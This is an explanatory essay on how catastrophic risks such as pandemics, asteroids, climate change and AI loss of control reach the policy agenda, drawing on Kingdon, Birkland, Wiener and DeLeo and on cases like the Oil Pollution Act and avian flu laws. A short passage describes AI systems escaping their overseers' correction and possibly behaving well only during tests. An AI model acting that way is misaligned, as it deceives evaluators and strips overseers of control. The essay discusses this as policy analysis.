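# How catastrophic risks reach the policy agenda without a prior disaster

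## What it means for a risk to reach the agenda before it does harm

A catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill very large numbers of people or leave whole societies unable to function. Long-standing examples include pandemics, severe climate change and the impact of a large asteroid, and some governments now include the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments often legislate on a danger only after it has hurt people. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives two American examples. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed aviation security across the world. Waiting for a first disaster is tolerable with oil spills, because a country survives the first one and can prepare for the next, but it is a poor approach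 to a danger whose first full occurrence might do irreparable harm.

Rob DeLeo, a political scientist, uses the term anticipatory policymaking for government action on a problem before its main harm occurs. Explaining how such action comes about is part of research on agenda setting, the branch of political science that asks why officials take up a few problems and neglect the rest. In *Policymaking in times of crisis*, Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont (2025) write that political leaders face so much information that they ignore most issues and leave them to lower-level officials, who may lack the authority to make important decisions. A risk that has not yet hurt anyone competes for those leaders' time with problems that are already doing harm.

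### From public attention to lasting implementation

People say that a problem is "on the agenda" when newspapers write about it, when a committee holds a hearing on it, or when a law on it passes. These events can be years apart, and a risk can stall at any point. Cobb and Elder (1971), in *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, distinguished the systemic agenda from institutional agendas. The systemic agenda is the broad set of controversies that a society considers appropriate for politics. An institutional agenda is the narrower set of matters that a particular government body is actively considering, such as the bills on a legislative calendar or the cases on a court's docket.

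Cobb and Elder expected institutional agendas to lag behind public controversy, partly because officials have little time and spend it on older items. Some of these are unresolved, as medical care was in Congress through the 1950s and early 1960s, and others, such as Social Security, come up for periodic amendment. A new item needs the support of at least some key decision makers to reach the agenda. A catastrophe that has never happened is about as new as an item can be, and it has no victims to lobby for action.

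When specialists are the first to notice a danger, an official body may also start work on it well before the public hears of it. In DeLeo and colleagues' chronology of COVID-19, American health agencies began to act in the first week of January 2020, while widespread press coverage started only in February and March.

Researchers measure public attention mostly through news stories and opinion polls. The Policy Agendas Project, which maintains a large set of data on American policymaking, samples the news by taking the first entry on every odd-numbered page of the *New York Times* Index, and adds the answers to Gallup's poll question about the country's most important problem. It tracks the institutional agenda through congressional hearings and bills, binding decisions through public laws and executive orders, and money through the budget authority that Congress grants each year, adjusted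 for inflation. Its staff sort nearly all of this data into one set of topics, so researchers can follow a subject from news coverage to the budget. The file of bills holds 463,929 entries for 1947 to 2016, but a single member can introduce a bill that no one else reads. Hearings are better evidence of active consideration because a committee has to set aside time for them.

DeLeo and colleagues used another common measure, entries in the *Congressional Record*, which records what members say on the floor. They counted entries that named any of several new diseases and *New York Times* stories that did so in the headline or opening paragraph, then compared both counts with worldwide case numbers over 103 quarters, from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. The average quarter had about 183 stories and 40 entries. COVID-19 cases were associated with a large rise in both. Press and congressional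 attention seem to have differed for two other diseases. Cases of H5N1 bird flu were associated with more entries but not detectably more stories, while the reverse was true of cases in the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The estimates are imprecise, so chance may explain some of that contrast, but it would still be unwise to use news coverage as a measure of Congress's attention.

Public attention may also influence policymakers on some aspects of an issue but not others. Schiff (2024), reviewed in Signé's *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026), found that public discussion of AI's economic side on social media led congressional attention. Discussion of its ethical side had no such effect, even though members were giving more attention to ethics over the same period.

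Reaching the agenda comes before a binding decision and does not guarantee one. DeLeo and colleagues point to school shootings, which repeatedly reach the agenda but seldom change the law, because opposing camps use the same moment to press rival accounts of the problem. Several scholars whom Signé reviews therefore divide the process into two windows. In the agenda window, advocates get a proposal or a commitment onto the agenda. In the later decision window, they need a majority that can survive vetoes and party bargaining. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found a matching pattern in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, where institutional friction, the resistance to change created by rules and procedures, grew at later stages of policymaking.

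Somebody then has to carry out the decision and keep doing so. Shafi and Mallinson's comparison of 80 countries during COVID-19, summarised by Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, found that federal and unitary states changed policy in similar bursts, but federal states had significantly higher death rates, which suggests problems with implementation. Prevention is also hard to sustain because a programme that works produces no events to remind people why it exists. The signs of lasting implementation are budgets that survive several elections, posts that stay filled and exercises that officials still hold ten years on. Much of it depends on institutional devices, meaning standing rules, bodies, measurements, funds or exercises that make a government return to a risk without a new event.

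### Kingdon's three streams

The most widely used account of how problems reach government comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984 after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon treated noticing a problem, developing options and choosing among them as separate streams, each moving at its own pace. He rejected the textbook view that these happen in order, with the civil service supplying options once officials have noticed a problem.

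The problem stream contains the conditions that people want government to deal with. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists in agencies, universities, legislative offices and interest groups circulate and revise, often for years. A proposal is more likely to succeed if it looks technically feasible, fits the specialists' values, costs a tolerable amount and could win support from the public and elected politicians. The politics stream covers elections, changes of government, pressure from organised groups and what politicians take to be the national mood.

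Major change becomes possible in a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Most windows close unused. The people or groups who use one are often policy entrepreneurs, who spend time and resources joining a problem to a proposal when a window opens. They usually have the proposal beforehand, because attention shifts faster than anyone can draft a serious law. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. An advocate who can prove a danger but cannot name a workable remedy is therefore in a weak position.

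Scholars have applied the multiple streams framework in at least 65 countries. It is loose enough to fit many settings, but this also makes it hard to test, because after almost any reform one can find three streams that appear to have met. It is more useful for asking what was missing in a given case than for predicting the next one.

Kingdon named three things that move the problem stream. Indicators are repeated measurements that show a problem growing or shrinking. Focusing events are sudden occurrences that draw attention to it. Feedback is what officials learn about existing programmes from evaluations and complaints. In 2020, for example, small firms told Congress that the rules of its pandemic loan scheme were too rigid, and Congress loosened them.

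A risk that has done no harm is short of feedback, indicators and focusing events. No programme exists to generate feedback, unless one for a related risk also covers the danger. Indicators may exist, but they measure a cause, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, rather than the harm itself, as a count of disease cases does. Someone has to supply the theory that connects the cause to the harm, and opponents can attack that theory without disputing the measurements. DeLeo's work on indicators that build up slowly or quickly is relevant to how much this disadvantage matters. Whether such a risk can have a focusing event depends largely on how the term is defined.

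### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, to cover crises and disasters but also a policymaker's personal experience and symbols that catch on, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, argues in a conference draft that scholars should stop counting personal experiences and symbols, because neither happens at a definite time and place (*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, 2019).

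Birkland's own definition, from his 1997 book *After Disaster*, sets out conditions that a researcher can check one at a time. A potential focusing event is relatively rare, and it is sudden, so no one has weeks to prepare a position. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and that harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time, so anyone who would rather keep it quiet gets no head start. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention they will draw.

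DeLeo and colleagues checked COVID-19 against Birkland's conditions. It was rare and plainly harmful. It was not sudden for Americans, since about two months passed between the first reports from China and the first known community spread in the United States. It also struck the whole world, and officials knew of it before the public did. COVID-19 still dominated Congress for months without meeting most of the conditions, so the conditions describe only one route to the agenda.

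The third condition matters most for risks that have not yet materialised. It allows an event that only reveals possible harm to count as a focusing event. A focusing event therefore need not be a disaster, if "disaster" means an event that has already done great damage. So the claim that governments need a focusing event does not imply that people must die before governments respond.

### Precursor harm, near misses and warning shots

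Precursor harm is damage of the same kind as the feared catastrophe, but smaller and earlier. SARS, which made more than 8,000 people ill between 2002 and 2004 and killed more than 770, was precursor harm for a coronavirus pandemic. A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm of the feared kind but did little or none, such as the close passage of an asteroid. An event can be both. H5N1 bird flu caused precursor harm by killing some of the people it infected, but it was also a near miss for a pandemic because the virus never came to spread easily between people.

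The term "warning shot", from the debate about AI, means an event, harmful or not, that makes a larger future danger believable to people who can act. Because the definition depends on the event's effect on its audience, a harmless laboratory demonstration may be a warning shot, while a deadly accident that officials explain away is not. As with Birkland's "potential" events, an observer can apply the label with confidence only afterwards. A forecast that a warning shot will move governments is close to true by definition and doesn't identify which events will turn out to be warning shots.

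Slowness, invisibility and the absence of precursor harm are separate properties of a danger, though writers on neglected risks often conflate them. A danger is slow if its main harm unfolds over a long time, invisible if no one can observe it building up even with instruments, and without precursor harm if no smaller cases have already hurt people. Asbestos disease develops slowly and goes unnoticed for a long time, yet it had many victims before most governments banned the material. A large asteroid on a collision course would strike in seconds, but astronomers might have tracked it for decades.

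| Risk | Speed of the main harm | Can anyone observe the danger building up? | Precursor harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Decades or longer | Yes, with instruments | Yes, and growing |
| Pandemic | Weeks to months | Yes, where laboratories test and report | Yes, in smaller outbreaks |
| Asteroid impact | Seconds to hours for the first damage | Yes, if telescopes have found the object | Almost none |
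| Loss of control of AI | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The entry for climate change depends on the date. When continuous measurements of carbon dioxide began at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, hardly anyone could point to damage from warming. Today people can point to heatwaves and floods, though estimating how much warming contributed to any one of them requires statistical comparison. A risk can therefore begin to cause precursor harm while governments are still debating it.

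Pandemics leave much less time. Doctors identified COVID-19 in December 2019, and the World Health Organization called it a pandemic in March 2020. Governments gain experience from smaller outbreaks, but only with particular diseases, and a different disease may cause the next pandemic.

Asteroids come closest to being a danger that people know only by calculation. In 1908 an object exploded over Tunguska, a sparsely populated part of Siberia, and flattened a large area of forest. In 2013 another broke up over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, most of them through broken glass. Both did far less damage than the catastrophe astronomers worry about, which is known from geology.

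Loss of control of AI means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who can no longer stop or correct them. Some researchers expect it to happen abruptly, if at all. Others picture people gradually handing decisions to machines, with no single moment of failure. Sceptics doubt that the danger is real. Test scores measure what systems can do, which is a possible cause of loss of control, but the scores would be misleading if a system behaved well only during tests. Developers may know of an incident long before officials or the public do.

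Precursor harm is the hardest entry to settle because its definition requires damage "of the same kind". Whether the AI incidents that companies disclosed from July 2026 on qualify depends on whether one sees them as small losses of control or as ordinary computer security failures. People who disagree about the catastrophe will tend to disagree about this classification too, so an incident alone cannot settle the argument.

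The main views on how catastrophic risks reach government differ on the role of a disaster. One is that governments will not make costly and binding decisions without one. Another is that a disaster speeds up decisions that evidence or warnings could also bring about. A third is that disasters are an unreliable prompt for action, because they may come too late or lead officials to the wrong remedy.

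## The view that governments act only after a disaster

Many people who work on catastrophic risks believe that governments will not pay for serious precautions until a disaster forces them to. The belief usually comes from watching past disasters, but there is also an argument for it, which begins with limited attention. Officials, and the journalists and voters who press them, cannot take up every danger, so they have to judge which ones are likely enough to deserve their time.

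People judge likelihood partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates it with a 1973 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. More English words have "R" as their third letter than as their first, but words that begin with "R" are easier to think of, and most respondents guessed that they were more common. *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (Arithmetic of Compassion, 2019) quotes the journalist Bryan Walsh, who thinks that people also trust emotional memories over numbers when they judge risk. Nobody has an emotional memory of civilisation collapsing, so this habit leaves people unprepared for it.

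People therefore underestimate how likely a risk is, or don't think of it at all, when they remember no instance of it. Until it has victims, it loses out to problems whose victims can lobby for action. Politicians may have a further reason to wait, since Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness.

This argument is weakest where it infers that rare risks will be neglected. Yudkowsky also describes a 1978 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. People tended to overestimate rare but vivid causes, such as tornadoes, and to underestimate common but less vivid ones, such as diabetes. People can picture things they have never lived through, and anyone who has seen a disaster film can imagine an asteroid strike. Governments also employ specialists who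 work from models and measurements. So the argument gives a good reason to expect governments to neglect unprecedented risks in general, but it doesn't show that they can never act on one.

### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

The best-known academic version of this view comes from Jonathan Wiener, an American law professor. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that people misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophic risks in a way that differs from the tragedy of the commons, in which many users of a shared resource each gain by taking a little more and together ruin it. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a page on Wiener's lecture for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, adds that societies can overcome tragedies of the commons if they learn from experience to act together. Fishing communities, for example, can see their catches fall, agree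 on quotas and adjust them if the fish do not return, but societies cannot make repeated attempts like this with a rare catastrophe.

Wiener names three mechanisms behind the neglect of catastrophic risks. One is the unavailability heuristic, which is the availability heuristic applied to events without precedent. People cannot recall an example, so they treat the danger as remote.

Mass numbing means that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of potential victims, and may even shrink as the number rises. One identifiable child in danger can move people more than a forecast of a million deaths. This matters because the case for preparing for a rare catastrophe depends on its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a billion people has the same expected toll as a million certain deaths every year. People who perceived a tenth of the true probability and a tenth of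 the true loss would respond to a hundredth of the expected harm, because the two errors multiply.

Underdeterrence concerns the people who create a risk or fail to control it. Courts can make a company pay for an accident, and voters can remove a government that handled a flood badly, but these threats work only if the court, the voters and the money survive the event. A company also cannot lose more than it owns. If its assets are worth A and an accident with probability p would cause a loss of L, its expected liability is p times the smaller of A and L. Once L exceeds A, a worse accident adds nothing to the company's liability. This would be true even if its managers understood the danger perfectly, so better public information would not fix underdeterrence, though it might fix the other two.

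Wiener thinks that for rare catastrophes, the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty, which is the reason advocates usually give. Almost every new product is uncertain in some way, and governments mostly handle this by allowing the product, watching what happens and correcting mistakes. If a medicine turns out to be harmful, people will have suffered, but regulators are still there to withdraw it and know more than they did. Governments cannot rely on this method where the first mistake might be irreparable. On this reasoning, an asteroid impact may justify precaution even though its probability is fairly well known, while a much more uncertain but recoverable risk may not.

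Governments then have to rely on foresight instead of experience, and the public may not ask them to act. In the usual disputes over risk, ordinary people worry more than experts do, but Wiener expects experts to worry more about uncommons risks. If he is right, officials who wait for public pressure are relying on the group less likely to apply it. But he does not conclude that every imaginable catastrophe deserves heavy spending. He warns about misplaced priorities and about risk–risk trade-offs, in which a precaution against one danger makes another worse. For example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might slow global warming but might also disrupt rainfall that millions of people depend on.

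Wiener predicts that catastrophic risks will be neglected, but his advice would be pointless if governments could act only after a disaster. His advice fits better with the claim that neglect is normal but institutions can sometimes correct it.

### Which disasters changed the agenda

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and tries to explain why some drew far more political attention than others. Lecture slides on the book from MIT OpenCourseWare list the factors in his model as media coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, the number of participants in the discussion, and tone, meaning attitudes towards existing policy. The model explained attention to earthquakes better than attention to hurricanes. According to the slides, this is because there was more politics around earthquakes, so people's ideas about policy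 made more difference.

Birkland also studied what witnesses told congressional committees. Witnesses who discussed a particular earthquake spoke mostly about disaster relief. When witnesses weren't discussing a particular earthquake, their main subject was the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which Congress set up in 1977 to fund research and promote safer building. Hurricane witnesses spoke mostly about relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular hurricane.

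This is hard to reconcile with the view that only disasters bring prevention to government's attention. A recent earthquake seems to have shifted discussion towards paying for the damage, whereas prevention was the main topic when no single earthquake dominated. This is probably because earthquakes had a standing programme and a community of scientists and engineers with an interest in defending it. However, the comparison covers only the main topic, not how much hearing time Congress gave to prevention.

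Birkland's later article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it studied changed which issues dominated their policy area. Some also led interest groups to mobilise. Groups often fought over how broadly to define the issue. After a tanker accident, for example, environmentalists would want to discuss the whole oil industry, while the company would prefer to discuss one ship. An encyclopedia article, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, likewise stresses that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas.

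Birkland's results are good evidence that disasters change what officials discuss, but weaker evidence that they affect binding decisions.

### The *Exxon Valdez* and the Oil Pollution Act

On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for roughly fourteen years. Few members objected in principle to making polluters pay. They disagreed mainly over whether a federal law should override state laws, some of which set no limit on what a spiller owed. The House tended to want a single national regime, which shipping and oil companies preferred, but senators who wanted to protect the states' powers opposed it. In 1986 Congress created a trust fund for spills but did not authorise anyone to spend the money.

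The spill made this stalemate much harder to defend. Television showed dead seabirds and otters for weeks, and in June 1989 three more vessels spilled oil in American waters within about a day. Both chambers approved the final text of the Oil Pollution Act without a vote against it, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in August 1990, seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. The Act raised liability limits, opened the trust fund, required response plans from operators and double hulls on new tankers, and phased out older single-hull tankers over a long period. It left the states free to impose stricter liability. The members who had held out for a national regime gave up their main demand, probably because continuing to block the bill looked like siding with Exxon.

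The *Exxon Valdez* spill is strong evidence that a disaster can break a deadlock. Congress had failed for over a decade to settle a dispute that it settled within a year and a half of the spill, and it is hard to think of another change in those months that could explain the difference. But oil spill liability had been on the institutional agenda all along, in bills and hearings. The disaster opened what Signé's sources call the decision window, and Congress could act quickly because years of failed bills had left it with most of the provisions it needed. The case therefore provides little evidence about how an unfamiliar danger first reaches the agenda.

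Earlier spills had not settled the dispute either. The tanker *Argo Merchant* broke up off Massachusetts in December 1976 and lost more than 7 million gallons of oil. The accident was well publicised, and Congress tightened tanker safety rules in 1978 but still could not agree on liability.

### Why interest fades

Supporters of the disaster view often add that governments have to act quickly, because interest will not last. The standard account of this is the economist Anthony Downs's *Up and down with ecology* (1972), which argues that American public attention follows an "issue-attention cycle", in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent and then fades from view while still largely unsolved.

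In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but few other people notice. Then a dramatic series of events, or some other cause, makes the public alarmed about the problem and enthusiastic about solving it quickly. Downs gave the urban riots of 1965 to 1967 as an example of such events. People then realise how much a solution would cost and what sacrifices it would require from groups that benefit from the present arrangement. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and others grow bored, and by then a newer problem is usually attracting attention. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional bursts of interest, but most of the agencies and programmes that the government created during the alarm survive.

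Downs thought that problems go through this cycle when they harm only a minority, their causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting. A catastrophe that has not happened fits this description closely. It harms nobody yet, while the activities that cause it, such as burning fossil fuels, may benefit nearly everyone. Within a few months of a disaster, most people are again unharmed, and the costs of prevention become more noticeable than the harm.

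But Downs's account also weakens the claim that attention requires harm. He observed that concern about the environment had grown much faster than the environment had changed, and thought conditions were usually worse before the public took an interest than afterwards. If concern depends so little on the amount of damage, something other than a new disaster can presumably cause it.

Downs relied on his own observation and did not measure the cycle. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by counting the 2,071 times the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and mid-1982. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, which came during the period of greatest public concern or the one just after. In defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport, activity after the peak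 was on average 66% higher than before it. Part of that rise may come from the unequal lengths of the periods, since the "1930s" cover only about seven years and the "1970s" more than twelve. Reorganising an agency also does not necessarily change what it does. Still, the result supports Downs's remark that a problem does not return to its original obscurity.

Peters and Hogwood noticed that Downs did not make clear whether people discover the costs before or after the government responds. If the government responds first, the surge of interest has already produced agencies and programmes, which remain after the public loses interest. Whether a disaster has any lasting effect may therefore depend on how quickly the government responds.

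### The warning shot in AI policy

People concerned about advanced AI have adopted much of this thinking. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could get world leaders to act on AI safety. He also said that nearly all the heads of the leading AI companies had admitted that AI poses an enormous risk to humanity, and that in private they wished they could stop. On his account, these executives already know about the danger but would still need a disaster to make them change course.

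AI safety researchers often discuss the milder idea of a warning shot, a visible failure that need not hurt anyone. Early arguments about AI often assumed that there would be no warning shots, because a dangerous system would appear to work well until it was too late to stop it. AI progress has been more gradual than those arguments supposed, so more people now expect warning shots. Some of them want to draft legislation and brief officials in advance, so that a proposal is ready when a failure draws attention. This is a sensible lesson to take from the Oil Pollution Act.

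It is less clear that a usable warning shot will come. Even if governments need a disaster before they act, that is no reason to expect a survivable one to happen first. Oil spills vary in size, so a country can expect a bad one before the worst possible one, but Wiener's argument concerns risks for which nobody can count on this. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that warning shots for AI are unlikely to be clear and that informed people can already see plenty of warning signs. If so, people whose plan depends on one unmistakable event could keep waiting for it while explaining away a series of ambiguous ones.

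### Do laws need disasters?

Disasters often precede laws, but this does not mean that laws require disasters. Most of the evidence cannot show that they do, because researchers have usually chosen cases in which a disaster occurred.

A study of disasters alone cannot show whether they make major laws more likely. Suppose a researcher studies 40 disasters and finds that a major law followed 10 of them, or 25%. The researcher would still need to know how often such laws passed in comparable periods without a disaster. Suppose there were 200 such periods. If no laws passed in any of them, the view that governments act only after a disaster would look very strong. If laws passed in 50 of them, the rate would again be 25%, and disasters would have made no difference.

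Looking backwards from famous laws for a cause creates a different problem, because some kinds of disaster are so common that one will often precede a law by coincidence. If a kind of disaster occurs at random, on average once every three years, the chance of at least one in the two years before any given date is 1 − e^(−2/3), or about 49%. Nearly half of all laws on the subject would then follow a disaster within two years, even if disasters had no influence on them.

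Birkland avoids a common mistake by including disasters that led to little change as well as those that led to a lot. But he studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, all of which have happened more than once. His findings are therefore a poor guide to how governments treat dangers that have not yet caused a disaster.

Peters and Hogwood, who did not start from disasters, found surges of government activity with several kinds of origin. Some came from the Depression and the Second World War, and others from President Johnson's Great Society programmes and the environmental movement. This suggests that a government can become very active without a sudden disaster. But poverty and pollution were already hurting people, so the finding doesn't settle how governments respond to harm that is only expected.

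One counterexample is enough to refute the strictest version of the disaster view, that governments never act first. In 2005 Congress instructed NASA to find most of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across, although no asteroid was known to have destroyed a town. A defender could fairly answer that searching the sky is cheap and threatens no industry, and that the view was always about decisions that are costly to powerful groups. This narrower claim is more plausible, and the long fight over oil spill liability is some evidence for it. To test it, researchers would have to start from a list of dangers, including some that had done little visible harm when governments took them up, and compare decisions of similar cost.

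## The view that slowly accumulating evidence can be enough

In December 2006, Congress passed a law to prepare the United States for a pandemic. Much of the concern was about H5N1 bird flu, which had by then infected fewer than 300 people worldwide, none of them in the United States. The episode is the main evidence for the view that officials will sometimes act on slowly accumulating measurements without waiting for a disaster. It is also useful for testing the disaster view, because a fair test needs a danger that had done little visible harm when a government took it up.

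Rob DeLeo developed the theory behind this view, starting with bird flu. In *Anticipatory‐Conjectural Policy Problems* (2010), he set out to extend Birkland's idea of a focusing event to problems that had not yet substantively affected a population. His 2015 book, *Anticipatory Policymaking*, added American debates over nanotechnology and global warming. In each of these debates the main harm is projected, so people argue about how likely and how bad it is as well as about what to do.

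DeLeo puts more hope in indicators than in the other two things that Kingdon thought could move the problem stream. He told Murphy, in *Getting Ready for Disaster*, that counts of cases and deaths let specialists see a trend and project it forward. But the counts will influence officials only if someone persuades them that the figures signal a coming crisis, and other people will be arguing that they don't.

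### Rapid and gradual accumulation

DeLeo, in *Information Matters…Sometimes*, describes two patterns in the growth of disease counts. In rapid accumulation, large numbers of cases build up within months or even weeks. The Ebola epidemic of 2014, for example, was more than 15 times as large as all earlier Ebola outbreaks combined. Such growth almost always gets attention because a large crisis has already begun. Officials then spend their time managing the crisis, and policy entrepreneurs have too little time to organise support for a proposal. DeLeo found that the federal government created few new laws or programmes during these periods.

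In gradual accumulation, cases arrive in small numbers over months or years and suggest that something larger may follow. Officials often ignore them. DeLeo thinks that when officials do take notice, substantive policy change is much more likely than under rapid growth in cases, because specialists have time to develop proposals and supporters have time to gather votes.

Slow dangers could still lead to preparedness laws less often than fast ones, because officials may notice fewer of them. The chance of a law is the chance that officials notice a danger, multiplied by the chance that they legislate once they have noticed it. Suppose they notice 10% of slow dangers and legislate on half of those, while they notice nearly all fast dangers and legislate on 10% of those. Slow dangers would then lead to a law 5% of the time, and fast ones almost 10% of the time. DeLeo gives no rates, so these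 figures are only an illustration, but his claims are compatible with governments neglecting most slow dangers.

DeLeo and colleagues later added a second dimension, the length of time over which an event's effects last.

| | Short duration | Long duration |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual accumulation | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little attention | Avian flu from 2003: preparedness laws |
| Rapid accumulation | SARS in 2003: strong but brief attention | COVID-19: lasting attention, relief laws |

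Duration is hard to define, though. Ebola returned repeatedly through the 1990s and 2000s, and avian flu was also a string of small outbreaks in different countries. The table lists Ebola as many short events and avian flu as one long event, perhaps because officials came to see avian flu as a single growing threat. If so, duration is partly a result of attention and can't explain it.

### How avian flu reached Congress

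H5N1 first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997, when 18 fell ill and six died. It reappeared in 2003 and spread through poultry in Southeast Asia. The World Health Organization confirmed 46 human cases in 2004, 98 in 2005, 115 in 2006 and 88 in 2007, and about 60% of these patients died. Nearly all had caught the virus from birds. Specialists watched each new cluster closely, because a virus that spread between people as easily as seasonal flu would be catastrophic even if it killed a much smaller share of patients.

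Nobody could say how large a bird flu catastrophe would be. *Bird Flu* (2005), an article in the Pan American Health Organization's magazine *Perspectives in Health*, gave estimates ranging from 2 million to nearly 100 million deaths. By then the disease and the culls had killed more than 140 million birds.

Someone still had to make these figures a political issue. In *Pandemic Influenza Risk Communication* (2004), the consultants Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard judged that experts were trying hard to rouse the public, but that governments and international agencies were undermining them with over-optimistic claims about drugs and vaccines. In 2005 the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm warned in *Foreign Affairs* that the world was unprepared, and the senators Barack Obama and Richard Lugar gave a similar warning in the *New York Times*. That summer President George W. Bush read John Barry's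 history of the 1918 influenza pandemic and pressed his staff for a plan.

Tevi Troy, who worked in Bush's White House and later at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), writes in *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* (The New Atlantis) that SARS, the 2001 anthrax letters and rising human deaths from H5N1 all made policymakers more aware of the danger. In November 2005 Bush announced a $7 billion strategy that covered vaccines, antiviral drugs, preparations at home and cooperation abroad. Michael Leavitt, the health secretary, defended the plan before a House committee, accompanied by officials including Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist, and Julie Gerberding, who ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) (NIH, *The National Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response Plan Hearing*).

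Congress passed the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREPA) in December 2005, as part of a defence spending bill that also supplied $3.8 billion for pandemic preparations. PREPA protects manufacturers from lawsuits over vaccines and drugs supplied for a public health emergency. Bush had called the burden of litigation one of the greatest obstacles to making vaccines in the United States. Republican leaders added the act to the bill late, and several Democrats objected that it left injured patients with too little compensation. The protection applied only once HHS had issued a declaration for each kind of product. Troy recalls that in 2007 and 2008 HHS issued declarations only after political appointees overcame "quiet but persistent bureaucratic opposition".

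The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) followed in December 2006. Senator Richard Burr, a Republican from North Carolina, led the work on it, with support from both parties. The Act put the health secretary in charge of the federal medical response to public health emergencies, with a new assistant secretary to coordinate it. It also created an agency to pay for the development of vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary market.

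This sequence fits DeLeo's account well. Human cases had been accumulating for about three years when PAHPA passed, which gave its supporters time to negotiate the text. They could also build on older laws. Congress had taken over vaccine makers' liability once before, in 1976, and PAHPA revised parts of a 2002 bioterrorism law.

Officials also had reasons other than avian flu to worry about preparedness. In October 2004 British regulators suspended the licence of a factory that was due to supply about half of America's seasonal flu vaccine. Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, and Bush announced his influenza strategy about two months later, while critics were still attacking his administration for being unprepared. Katrina may well explain some of the urgency, and perhaps the words "All-Hazards" in the title of the 2006 Act, but it is less likely to explain why officials chose influenza.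 Britain had no comparable disaster, yet its government announced a first version of its own pandemic plan in early 2005 and published the final version that October. Probably officials focused on influenza because of bird flu, and recent shocks made American leaders more willing to spend money on it.

### Why Ebola and swine flu led to less

The Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s killed a large share of the people they infected, but Congress largely ignored them. The only concern DeLeo found was brief, and it was about someone turning the virus into a weapon. Members almost certainly knew about the disease. Richard Preston's book about it, *The Hot Zone*, was a bestseller in 1994, and a 1995 outbreak in Kikwit, Zaire, infected about 315 people. That was more than the worldwide total of known H5N1 cases from 2003 to the end of 2006.

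So the number of cases cannot explain why Congress acted on one disease and not the other. The way each disease spreads is a more plausible reason. Influenza travels through the air and was known to cause pandemics, whereas Ebola spreads mainly through contact with bodily fluids and its outbreaks had so far ended. Officials worried about influenza could also propose buying vaccine, but there was no Ebola vaccine to buy. This fits Kingdon's framework, in which a problem keeps officials' attention more easily when they know of a solution.

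Swine flu in 2009 was a case of rapid accumulation, hundreds of times larger than the avian flu outbreaks. Members of Congress debated the Obama administration's response at length. Most of the policy they enacted funded vaccines, according to DeLeo and colleagues. They had failures to investigate, since officials had projected 160 million doses by the autumn and then repeatedly lowered their estimates, at one point from 40 million to 28 million.

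DeLeo attributes the shortage of new laws to lack of time, but at least part of it has a simpler explanation. Congress had passed a preparedness law three years earlier. According to Troy's account in The New Atlantis, the Senate had not confirmed any of the new administration's top twenty appointees at HHS when the administration took up Bush's plan, which included a stockpile of 50 million courses of antiviral drugs. The pandemic also turned out milder than officials had feared, so legislators had little reason to pass another law, however much time they had. The 2009 case therefore can't show that rapid growth by itself prevents legislation.

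### The 2021 study of Congress and the press

The study by DeLeo and colleagues, which counted *Congressional Record* entries and *New York Times* stories over 103 quarters, puts numbers on the contrast between avian flu and COVID-19. The authors used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary more than a simple random process would produce. Such a model normally predicts the logarithm of the expected count:

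log(μ) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b₆z₆

μ is the expected number of entries in a quarter. Each z is the number of cases of one disease, measured in standard deviations above or below that disease's quarterly average. An increase of one in z multiplies μ by e^b.

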